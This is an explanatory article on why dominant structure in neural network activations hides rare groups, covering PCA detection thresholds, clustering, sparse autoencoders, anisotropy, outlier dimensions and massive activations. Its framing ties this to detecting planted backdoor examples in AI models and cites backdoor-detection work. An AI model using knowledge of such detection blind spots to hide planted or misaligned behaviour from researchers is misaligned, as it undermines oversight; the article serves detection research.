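# How dominant structure in neural network representations hides rare structure

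## When a large group hides a small one

A neural network turns each input, such as a word or an image, into long lists of numbers, one at each layer, and computes its output from them. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned collect these lists for thousands or millions of inputs and look for patterns, such as inputs that lie close together, directions along which the numbers vary, or single inputs far from all the others. They mostly use methods from ordinary statistics, and most of these summarise the data as a whole. The summary mainly reflects the largest groups of inputs, so a small group can barely affect it even when that group is well separated from the rest.

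The problem matters for AI safety because safety researchers are often looking for something rare, such as a few training examples that someone planted to make a model misbehave, or a dangerous behaviour that appears once in many thousands of conversations. The *bulk* is the part of the data that dominates an analysis through its variance, number of points or share of the training loss. *Minority structure* is a real feature or group of inputs that accounts for only a small share of the points or the variance.

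### Measurements and methods

An activation is the vector, or ordered list of numbers, that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token (a word or piece of a word). If the layer has 1,000 units, each token becomes a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A gradient measures how fast some quantity, usually the network's training error, changes as each number inside the network changes. If raising one weight by 0.01 raises the error by 0.02, the gradient for that weight is 2. Researchers can collect one gradient vector per training example and analyse these vectors as they would activations.

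The covariance of a set of vectors is a square table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how much two coordinates rise and fall together, as height and weight do across a group of people. This table is enough to calculate the variance along any direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, PC1, then the one with the most variance at right angles to it, PC2, and so on. For heights and weights, PC1 runs roughly from small, light people to tall, heavy ones. *Applying stability selection to consistently estimate sparse principal components* notes that biologists use PCA to look for new molecular subgroups, among other things, so people have long hoped that small groups will show up in the leading components.

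Clustering groups points that are close together. The common k-means method assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, which are chosen to keep the total squared distance between points and their centres small. With k = 2, it would separate the inhabitants of two distant towns by town. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) applies k-means to token activations with 1,000 clusters and treats the average of each cluster as a candidate concept.

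Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has equal variance and no two directions correlate. The Mahalanobis distance of a point is its distance from the mean, measured in units of the data's standard deviation in each direction. A point 5 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.5 if it lies along a direction with standard deviation 10, and 5 if the standard deviation is 1.

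A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that rebuilds each activation from a few features, which are directions in a large learned dictionary. One feature might be active only on legal text. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's values and applies a cut-off. Researchers train it on activations labelled, for instance, "French" or "not French". AUROC, a common score for such detectors, is the chance that a random anomalous case scores above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value of 0.9 means the anomalous case scores higher nine times in ten.

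Of these methods, only the probe needs labels, and results can differ a good deal between methods. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe on a physics model's activations predicted angular reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the validation criteria for that task. The comparison slightly favors the probe, which could combine all 256 dimensions. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared methods that work without labels on an image model. The best k-means cluster for "person" responded to roads, and PCA had no component for "toilet". People are common in photographs, so rarity cannot be the only thing that hides a group.

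### The covariance of a mixture

Suppose a share ε of the points belongs to a rare group and the rest to a main group, and the centre of the rare group lies at a displacement Δ from the centre of the main one. The covariance of all the points together is

(1−ε)Σ_main + εΣ_rare + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ

Here Σ_main and Σ_rare are the covariances of the two groups, each about its own centre, and ΔΔᵀ is the matrix of products of all pairs of coordinates of Δ, including each coordinate with itself. This matrix adds variance along Δ but none perpendicular to it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) derives the formula, and *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) gives the same one for two classes.

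The term (1−ε)Σ_main is the main group's own spread, barely reduced when ε is small. The term εΣ_rare is the rare group's own spread, scaled down by its share of the data, ε. If the main group has variance 1 in some direction, the rare group has variance 10, and ε is 0.001, the pooled variance there is 1.009. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) describes such a direction as "noise for the majority but a signal for a few observations".

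The term ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ comes from the distance between the groups. The overall centre lies εΔ from the main group's centre and (1−ε)Δ from the rare group's. The main points therefore contribute (1−ε)ε² and the rare points ε(1−ε)², which sum to ε(1−ε). The extra variance along Δ is ε(1−ε) times the squared length of Δ. If that squared length is much larger than the variance within both groups, PC1 points along Δ, as *Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* shows, and the scores on PC1 separate the groups cleanly. A rare group can be easy to tell apart even when Δ is much shorter than this.

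### One rare group in a thousand dimensions

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 activations with 1,000 dimensions, 99,900 come from a main group centred at zero, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The other 100 have the same noise around a centre 6 units away. The rare group's share, ε, is 0.001, so it adds 0.001 × 0.999 × 36, or about 0.036, to the variance along Δ, the direction between the two centres. The variance along Δ is therefore about 1.036, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction.

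With unlimited data, PCA would rank Δ first, because the variance along it, 1.036, is greater than 1. With 100,000 points, the sample variances differ randomly from the true ones. For a single direction chosen in advance, the standard error is about 0.0045, so an excess of 0.036 would be eight standard errors and easy to detect. But PCA searches all directions in a 1,000-dimensional space for the largest sample variance, and noise alone produces a large value in some of them.

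A result in random matrix theory gives the variance a direction needs to stand out from noise. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved it for a broad class of data as the numbers of points and dimensions grow together. The threshold depends on c, the number of dimensions divided by the number of points, which is 0.01 here. Noise alone pushes the top sample variance up to (1+√c)², or 1.21. A direction raises the top sample variance above that level only when its true variance exceeds 1+√c, or 1.1. The excess variance must therefore be greater than √(1000/100000) = 0.1, but the rare group supplies only 0.036. Below the threshold, PC1's overlap with the true direction also tends to zero, according to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026).

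The threshold is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005) that behaviour changes sharply there for complex-valued Gaussian data, and conjectured the same for real data. In *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010), Bloemendal and Virág proved the conjecture for a single special direction. The threshold on the true variance is 1.1, while 1.21 is the level that noise reaches in the sample. *EigenTrack* (2025), which applies the threshold to language model activations, mistakenly treats the two values as equivalent conditions on the true variance.

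More data lowers the threshold. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the limiting overlap between PC1 and the true direction, measured as the squared cosine of the angle between them, as (ω²−c)/(ω²+cω), or zero where that is negative. Here ω is the excess variance and c is the ratio of dimensions to points. With ω at 0.036, the overlap turns positive once c falls below 0.036², or about 0.0013. In 1,000 dimensions that takes about 770,000 points, and PCA then only begins to pick up the group. The overlap reaches roughly 0.5 at 1.5 million points and 0.9 at 7.7 million. The number of points needed to reach the threshold grows with the square of the rarity, so a group ten times rarer would need 77 million points, 7,700 of them rare. With the sample fixed at 100,000, the group would reach the threshold only if it lay 10 units away instead of 6, or had about 280 members instead of 100.

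Suppose someone knows Δ and projects every point onto it. Main points score around 0 and rare points around 6, both with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 4 catches about 98% of the rare points and lets through about 3 of the 99,900 main ones. The share of rare points caught depends only on the length of Δ and the threshold, not on how rare they are.

Assuming that Δ is known exactly is generous. A researcher would estimate it from labelled examples, and noise in the estimate tilts it away from the true direction. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, calculate the effect of this noise for two equal classes, and the same calculation applies to the rare group.

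| Method | Needs | Caught, of 100 new rare points | False alarms, of 99,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection on the true Δ, cut at 4 | exact direction | 98 | 3 |
| Δ estimated from 100 labelled rare points, cut at 4 | labels | 90 | 3 |
| Δ estimated from 10 labelled rare points, cut at 4 | labels | 18 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance, cut set for 3 false alarms | no labels | 0 | 3 |

With ten labelled examples, the detector's AUROC is still high, at about 0.985. But catching half the rare points would require lowering the threshold to about 3.1, which would produce about 100 false alarms alongside 50 correct detections. AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, which here is the fraction of all points that are rare.

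The Mahalanobis distance fails because it adds up the noise from all 1,000 dimensions. The squared distance averages 1,000 for a main point, with a standard deviation of about 45, and 1,036 for a rare point. Whitening changes almost nothing because the data are already nearly white.

### How firm the threshold is

The theorems describe infinitely large data sets, but the threshold also appears in finite genetic data sets. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, simulated two populations of equal size and varied the genetic divergence between them, using data sets of about a million genotypes. They found no statistical significance below the predicted divergence of about 0.001, and mostly enormous significance above it. They also ran STRUCTURE, a clustering program built on an explicit genetic model, on smaller simulated data sets, and it failed at about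 the same point as PCA.

It is harder to determine whether *every* method must fail there. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) shows that for Gaussian data with extra variance in one direction, PCA's threshold is the best possible under natural assumptions about that direction. But data with a rare group is far from Gaussian along Δ, since nearly all the points lie near 0 and a few lie near 6. A method that uses this difference in shape could succeed where PCA fails.

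Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, study the same set-up as the example, a known Gaussian with a small share of the points shifted, but test only whether a rare group exists. Their simplest test measures how far the overall average lies from zero. It has almost no power in the example because the rare group moves the average by only 0.006. They also prove that no test can succeed below a certain level, but the constant in this bound shrinks so fast as the shift gets longer that at length 6 the bound rules out nothing of interest.

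In principle, an exhaustive search could find the rare group if it scored every possible set of 100 points by how far its average is from zero. The true rare group scores about 6.8, and a standard tail bound shows that no set of 100 main points is likely to score above about 6.3. The search is impractical, though, because there are about 10³⁴² sets.

The same gap between what data contain and what a fast algorithm can extract appears in related problems. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (Perry and colleagues, 2016) reports that in some models slow procedures can succeed below the PCA threshold, where no known efficient procedure does. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) studies clustering, using low-degree polynomials of the data as a stand-in for fast algorithms. It shows that these polynomials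 can fail below the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold when the clusters are not too numerous, while an exact but very slow k-means search can succeed with less separation. *Low-degree polynomials lower bounds for clustering in small dimension* (Carpentier and Verzelen, 2026) notes that the conjecture linking such polynomials to all fast algorithms has since been disproved in its standard form, but still counts their failure among the strongest available arguments for a computational barrier. Both clustering papers assume groups of similar size, so their results are only an analogy for a group that makes up a thousandth of the data.

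### Separable, discoverable, absent

The rare group in the example is *separable*, meaning that a simple classifier can pick it out when given labels. But at 100,000 points it is not *discoverable* by PCA, k-means or Mahalanobis distance, the usual methods that work without labels. Much of the confusion about what an analysis of activations has shown comes from treating these two properties as the same.

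Lelarge and Miolane calculate the exact gap between learning with and without labels for two equal classes, using the best possible method with no limit on computing time. With as many points as dimensions, learning without labels beats chance only when the noise variance is below 1, on a scale where each class centre lies one unit from the midpoint. At a noise variance of exactly 1, the error rate on new points is about 16% if the centres are known, about 24% if every training point is labelled, and 50% if none are. Above that noise level, adding even many unlabelled points to a few labelled ones helps little.

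Whether a group can be discovered depends on the method and the amount of data as well as on the group itself. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) describes a case in which autoencoders find structure that PCA misses, though neither method uses labels. PCA can discover the rare group once there are around 770,000 points, even though the group itself hasn't changed.

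A group can also be *absent*, meaning that the network does not represent whatever sets these inputs apart. Δ is then zero, and no number of labels will help. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) use a practical test for whether a network represents something in *Representation biases*. An observer must be able to decode the information reliably from the activations, and changing the activations must alter the network's behaviour in the expected way.

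When an unlabelled analysis finds no group, the group may be absent, or it may be present but undiscoverable by that method. A labelled probe is more informative. If it succeeds on new examples, the group is separable at that layer, though success alone does not show that the network uses the information. If it fails, the group may be absent, the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or there may be too few labels, as with the ten examples in the table. Labels also require examples, and someone looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour has none.

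### Three ways a bulk dominates

*A few directions hold most of the variance.* The worked example favours PCA because its main group spreads equally in all directions, which real activations do not. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one, and did both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so the leading components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little organisation by the hard one. More data would not have changed that order, because the true variances differ. According to *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a naive PCA over all of a language model's activations would mix variance from games, layers and conditions and obscure the round-by-round structure,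 so the study runs PCA on averages by condition instead. Whitening is a more general remedy, and it can help when the rare group differs from the bulk along a direction of low variance.

*Most points form one dense mass.* A large group can hide a small one through its number of points alone, even if no direction stands out. In the worked example, k-means with two clusters lowers the total squared distance by about 3,600 if it gives the rare group its own centre, and by about 64,000 if it cuts the main group in half. It therefore splits the main group and puts the rare points in one of the halves. Both reductions grow in proportion to the sample, so the result would be the same at 770,000 points or at 770 million.

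*The training loss favours common structure.* An SAE learns its dictionary by reducing the average error over all activations, plus a penalty for using many features. In the worked example, a feature for the rare group could lower the average squared error by at most about 0.036. A feature of the same length that occurs in one point out of ten could lower it by about 3.2, roughly 90 times as much. When the dictionary has room for only one, training favours the common feature, even though a classifier trained on labels could detect either equally well.

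## Frequent words and outlier dimensions in language model embeddings

Researchers have long known that a few directions hold most of the variance in language model embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents a word or a sentence. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed embedding. Researchers also use activations from BERT, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which predicts the next word, as embeddings. In these models, a word's activation depends on its context. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If embeddings spread evenly over all directions, two random words would have a cosine near 0.

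The average cosine between the embeddings of random words is often well above zero. Mu and Viswanath (*All-but-the-Top*, 2017) found that in every set of fixed word embeddings they tested, the words share a common vector, between a sixth and a half as long as the average embedding. After they subtracted it, much of what remained lay in roughly 8 of the 300 dimensions. Ethayarajh (*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, 2019) measured the average cosine between random words in each layer of three language models. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

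This tendency of vectors to point in similar directions, called anisotropy, makes raw cosines hard to interpret. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average random pair, even though 0.95 seems high. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each measurement. This correction works well enough if anisotropy only adds a constant to every cosine, but in several models it does more than that.

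### A few coordinates that set the cosine

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into one term for each coordinate. The contribution of coordinate i to the cosine of u and v is

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The terms add up to the cosine, so the average of each term over many random pairs gives that coordinate's share of the anisotropy.

The vectors u = (20, 1, 2, −1) and v = (20, −1, −2, 1) have a cosine of 0.970, although it would be −1 without the first coordinate. The first coordinate contributes 0.985 to the cosine, and the other three contribute −0.015. The vector w = (5, 1, 2, −1) matches u in everything except the first coordinate, but its cosine with u is only 0.945. A nearest-neighbour search by cosine would therefore rank v above w as a neighbour of u.

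The error arises because the first coordinate varies. If it were 20 in all three vectors, w would be identical to u and would rank first. A large constant coordinate pushes every cosine towards 1 but can leave the ranking usable. If a large coordinate varies, it can dominate the ranking. To tell these effects apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates with the largest contributions and recalculated the cosines for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. The r² values below give the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain.

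| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top one | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
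| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and XLNet is another language model from the same period. GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet all have 768 coordinates per layer. In GPT-2, the top coordinate contributes three quarters of the average cosine similarity, but deleting it changes the pattern of similarities only moderately, so it mostly adds a constant offset. The next two coordinates produce most of the variation. In BERT, a single coordinate produces both the offset and the variation. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

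These coordinates often take special values for full stops and for the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two different inputs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions. Clustering the raw activations could therefore group tokens by position and punctuation more than by meaning.

The activations still encoded word meaning. Earlier studies had found that cosine similarities in the last layers of these models barely matched human ratings of word similarity, and some researchers concluded that those layers had become specialised for the training task. After Timkey and van Schijndel rescaled the coordinates, the later layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better.

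### How word frequency comes in

Word frequencies are extremely uneven. In large English corpora, "the" makes up about 6% of all words and "isotropy" about 3 in 100 million (Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues, *Zipfian Whitening*, 2024). Mu and Viswanath found that a word's frequency largely tracks the scores of its fixed embedding on the top two principal components. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that common words are densely packed in BERT's embedding space, while rare words are scattered with gaps around them.

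The relationship between word frequency and embedding geometry differs between models. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found word frequency in the top two components of BERT and XLNet but could not conclude the same for GPT-2. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found that rare words lie far from the origin in English BERT but near it in multilingual BERT.

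*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) connected token frequency to particular coordinates. LayerNorm rescales the activation in each layer, then multiplies every coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. In BERT, two coordinates have unusually large weights or biases in layer after layer. Setting the weights and biases at these two coordinates to zero, 48 numbers out of 110 million in the model, cut accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5% to 58.4%. Doing the same to two random coordinates did not change accuracy. Activations at the two outlier coordinates also correlated far more strongly than those at random coordinates with how common the input token was in the training data. RoBERTa has two coordinates that behave similarly.

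To test whether token frequency explains the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered text. In the first version, a separator token followed every sentence, and deleting the worst outlier lowered the MNLI score by 12.7 points. In the second, they replaced about half the occurrences of common tokens with rare ones, and the drop shrank to 2.4 points. This supports the frequency explanation, although the replacements also made the model weaker, which may account for part of the change. The third result fits less well, because that text had about a tenth as many separators, which are among the most frequent tokens, yet deleting the model's outlier lowered the score by 31.8 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

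Frequency is unlikely to be the whole cause of anisotropy. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, also found it in language models that read and predict single characters or bytes, in speech models and in some image models. In the speech models, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. One of these models was wav2vec 2.0, in which Puccetti and colleagues had found no outlier dimensions, so a model can apparently be anisotropic without them.

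### A built-in bet on common words

In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and recorded the activation from which it predicts the next token. They called a value extreme if its absolute value was in the top 1% across all coordinates and passages. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose median value is extreme, so its value is extreme for at least half the passages, unlike massive activations, which appear only at particular tokens.

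By this definition, each model has between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Macocco and colleagues ran two ablations, one that set the outlier dimensions to zero and one that set all the other dimensions to zero.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them | Different tokens predicted, full model | Without them | With only them |
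|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
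| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

In the first five models, removing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by about 5 to 18 points and made the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its outlier dimensions left, Pythia predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for another 5,015.

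A language model scores each candidate token by multiplying every dimension of the last activation by a learned weight for that token and adding up the products. Macocco and colleagues split each score into the part from outlier dimensions and the part from all other dimensions. When Pythia predicts the token "States", its outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", roughly as much as when it predicts "the". The model still predicts "States" because the other dimensions add more to its score than to the score of "the". The outlier dimensions thus add a nearly constant amount to the scores of common words, which the other dimensions have to outweigh when a rarer word fits the context.

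OPT, Gemma and Stable LM do not fit this account. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the scores nearly cancel out, which would explain why removing these dimensions lowers accuracy by less than half a point. With only its four outlier dimensions left, OPT predicted the token "I" for 46,181 passages. Stable LM loses more accuracy than any other model when its outlier dimensions are removed, but its predictions become less varied instead of more. All eight models have outlier dimensions, and in five models they clearly favour common words.

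### Why the ablations disagree

Puccetti and colleagues found that ablating outlier dimensions made BERT predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often. Ablation had the opposite effect in most of the newer models. Macocco and colleagues attribute this difference to the type of model and to the different criteria for choosing dimensions.

The ablations were also applied at different layers. Puccetti and colleagues zeroed their coordinates in every layer, so each later layer worked from damaged activations. One effect was that BERT's attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, stopped concentrating on punctuation and separators. Macocco and colleagues changed only the last layer, where almost all the processing was complete.

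Where a model stores its preference for common words probably matters too. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) traces BERT's preference to a bias in the prediction head, the part that turns the final activation into token scores. The activations that enter the head barely point in that direction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. Zeroing coordinates inside BERT would then weaken the evidence from context but leave the preference in place, so BERT would predict common words more often. In Pythia, zeroing the last layer's outlier dimensions removes much of the preference. This explanation fits both results, but none of the three studies tests it directly.

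### Correcting the embeddings

The simplest correction is to subtract the mean embedding from every vector. In the example with u, v and w, the first coordinates 20, 20 and 5 become 5, 5 and −10, which are still much larger in magnitude than the other coordinates. The cosine of u with its near-opposite v is now 0.63, and with its near-copy w it is −0.89, so the ranking is still wrong. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in real models, subtracting the mean brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates have very high variance.

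Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the example, this lowers the cosine of u with v to −0.69 and raises the cosine of u with w to 0.19, which puts them in the right order. Standardising did best of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared on four sets of human ratings, improving on the raw embeddings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector helped in every layer, though often by less.

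Mu and Viswanath instead delete whole directions. They subtract the mean, run PCA on the result and remove each vector's component along the top few directions, with a rule of thumb of one direction per hundred dimensions. Over seven sets of word pairs, agreement with human ratings rose by an average of 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The largest gain, from 46.4 to 52.0, was for GloVe on a set of rare words, as one would expect if the deleted directions mostly encoded word frequency. The method is sensitive to how many directions one removes. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven from the last layer of RoBERTa, the embeddings still matched human ratings poorly, and removing one worked better. In the last layer of GPT-2, no number gave a significant improvement. A variant in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) removes the top directions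 separately within each cluster of embeddings.

Whitening keeps every direction and, unlike standardising, also removes correlations between coordinates. In *WhiteningBERT*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021) applied it to sentence embeddings and tested them on seven sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The average correlation with the human ratings rose from 63.0 to 67.8 for BERT and from 59.5 to 67.7 for RoBERTa, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. It barely changed for LaBSE, a model already trained to place translations of the same sentence close together. On one of the seven sets, SICK, whitening lowered the scores of all four models tested by about 1 to 6 points.

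All of these methods need a mean or a covariance, and the result depends on what one averages over. A table of fixed embeddings has one row for each word, so "the" and "isotropy" count equally in an ordinary mean, although "the" is about a million times more common. Yokoi and colleagues weight each word by its frequency p(w). They subtract the weighted mean Σ p(w)w, calculate the covariance with the same weights, and whiten as usual. The scores below are for sentence embeddings on STS-B, one of the datasets that Huang and colleagues used.

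| Correction | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary whitening | 52.2 | 56.0 |
| Removing the mean and top components | 54.3 | 57.0 |
| Frequency-weighted whitening | 66.9 | 66.5 |

Giving common words more weight in the mean and covariance helps stop them dominating, because the mean and covariance then mostly describe the common words' signal. Subtracting this mean and rescaling by this covariance removes more of that signal and leaves informative rare words with longer vectors.

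Activations collected from running text don't need to be weighted by word frequency, because words like "the" already appear in the data as often as they do in the language. When Yokoi and colleagues cancelled this natural weighting in BERT, the score after whitening fell from 64.9 to 60.5.

These tests measure agreement with human ratings over many pairs of words or sentences, so they don't show whether a correction reveals a small group of unusual inputs. A group that makes up a thousandth of the tokens would hardly affect the score. Standardising and whitening stop a few coordinates from dominating through their scale, but they don't make a rare group any more common. Word frequency can also still matter when anisotropy is low. *PromptBERT* (2022) examined the input embeddings of three models and found only one set highly anisotropic, but word frequency and details of spelling distorted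 similarity in all three.

### Noise or a working part

Researchers disagree about whether outlier dimensions are a defect. According to *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026), some try to suppress them for wasting capacity and obscuring distinctions of meaning, while others regard anisotropy as a natural and possibly useful result of training. The paper argues that extreme dimensions have specialised functions. In a small Gemma model, for example, one dimension has by far its largest value at the start of the input, but it also responds strongly to words such as "biology" and "respiration" in a biology question.

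The evidence from ablations is mixed. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in one layer and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. Roh and colleagues zeroed single coordinates in every layer of Qwen-3-8B. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject cut average accuracy on exam questions from 73.3% to 22.0%, slightly below guessing. Picking those coordinates after seeing the results exaggerates the drop, but zeroing the hundredth most damaging coordinate lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, so selection can explain little of the 51-point fall. Whether an extreme coordinate matters therefore depends on the model, the layer and how later steps use it.

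A researcher can correct embeddings for analysis without settling this dispute. The correction changes a copy of the activations after the model has run, so the model's predictions stay the same. Ablation changes the activations that later layers use. If a coordinate averages 180 and later layers depend on a value near 180, setting it to zero can break the model even if the coordinate carries almost no information about the input. Subtracting 180 from the copy only keeps a constant from dominating cosine similarity. Damage from ablation is therefore not a reason to avoid standardising, and better similarity scores after standardising do not show that the model does not need the coordinate.

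Standardising and whitening are reversible as long as every direction has some variance, so they keep all the information in the activations and change only how much each direction counts. Removing the top components, however, permanently discards information. If a rare group differs from other inputs mainly along one of those components, removing that component also removes most of what distinguishes the group.

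## Massive activations and the scoring of sparse autoencoders

Language models also produce values much larger than those in outlier dimensions, but only at a few tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, using "activation" for a single number instead of the whole vector. They loosely defined a massive activation as a value above 100 in absolute value and at least about 1,000 times the median. At one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the layer's approximately 40,000 values were massive, and they were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

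A few massive activations can distort the usual scores for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained an SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance in a model's activations but missed a third of the variance outside the first principal component. They also found that the features that seemed most important were often the least likely to reappear when they repeated the training.

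### Where the values come from

Each layer of a language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward ones, add the huge values. The middle blocks barely change them, and a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of opposite sign. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also traced massive activations to a single early layer, in models of several sizes and families.

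Massive activations occur most often at the first token because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same transformation to it in every text, which turns it towards the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

Massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. Before each attention block, the model rescales each token's activation vector to a standard length. If a few huge values account for nearly all of a vector's length, rescaling shrinks the other values almost to zero, so tokens with these huge values end up with nearly identical vectors even when their meanings differ. Attention can then go to these tokens by default. Sun, Chen and colleagues found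 that the sinks add almost the same vector to every token's attention output, and so act as a constant term.

The model depends on these values even though they carry little information about the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama 2 7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. When they set the activations to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.9%.

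Models can also form sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalisation step after each block, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. Sinks were almost as common as before, and the model predicted text slightly better. Massive activations therefore seem to be a side effect of a common design, and models built differently may not have them.

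### How a few tokens come to dominate PC1

The rare group in the earlier example lay 6 units from the rest and added only 0.036 to the variance. Tokens with massive activations are also rare, but they lie so far from the rest that they dominate the variance, because the variance a rare group adds grows with the square of its distance.

Suppose ordinary tokens have an average squared distance of 1 from their centre, and 1% of tokens lie 60 units from that centre, all in the same direction. These distant tokens add 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,600, or about 36, to the variance, while all other variation adds about 1. PC1 points towards the distant tokens and holds about 97% of the variance. A small group of tokens therefore dominates the variance and hides nearly everything that the model represents about the text.

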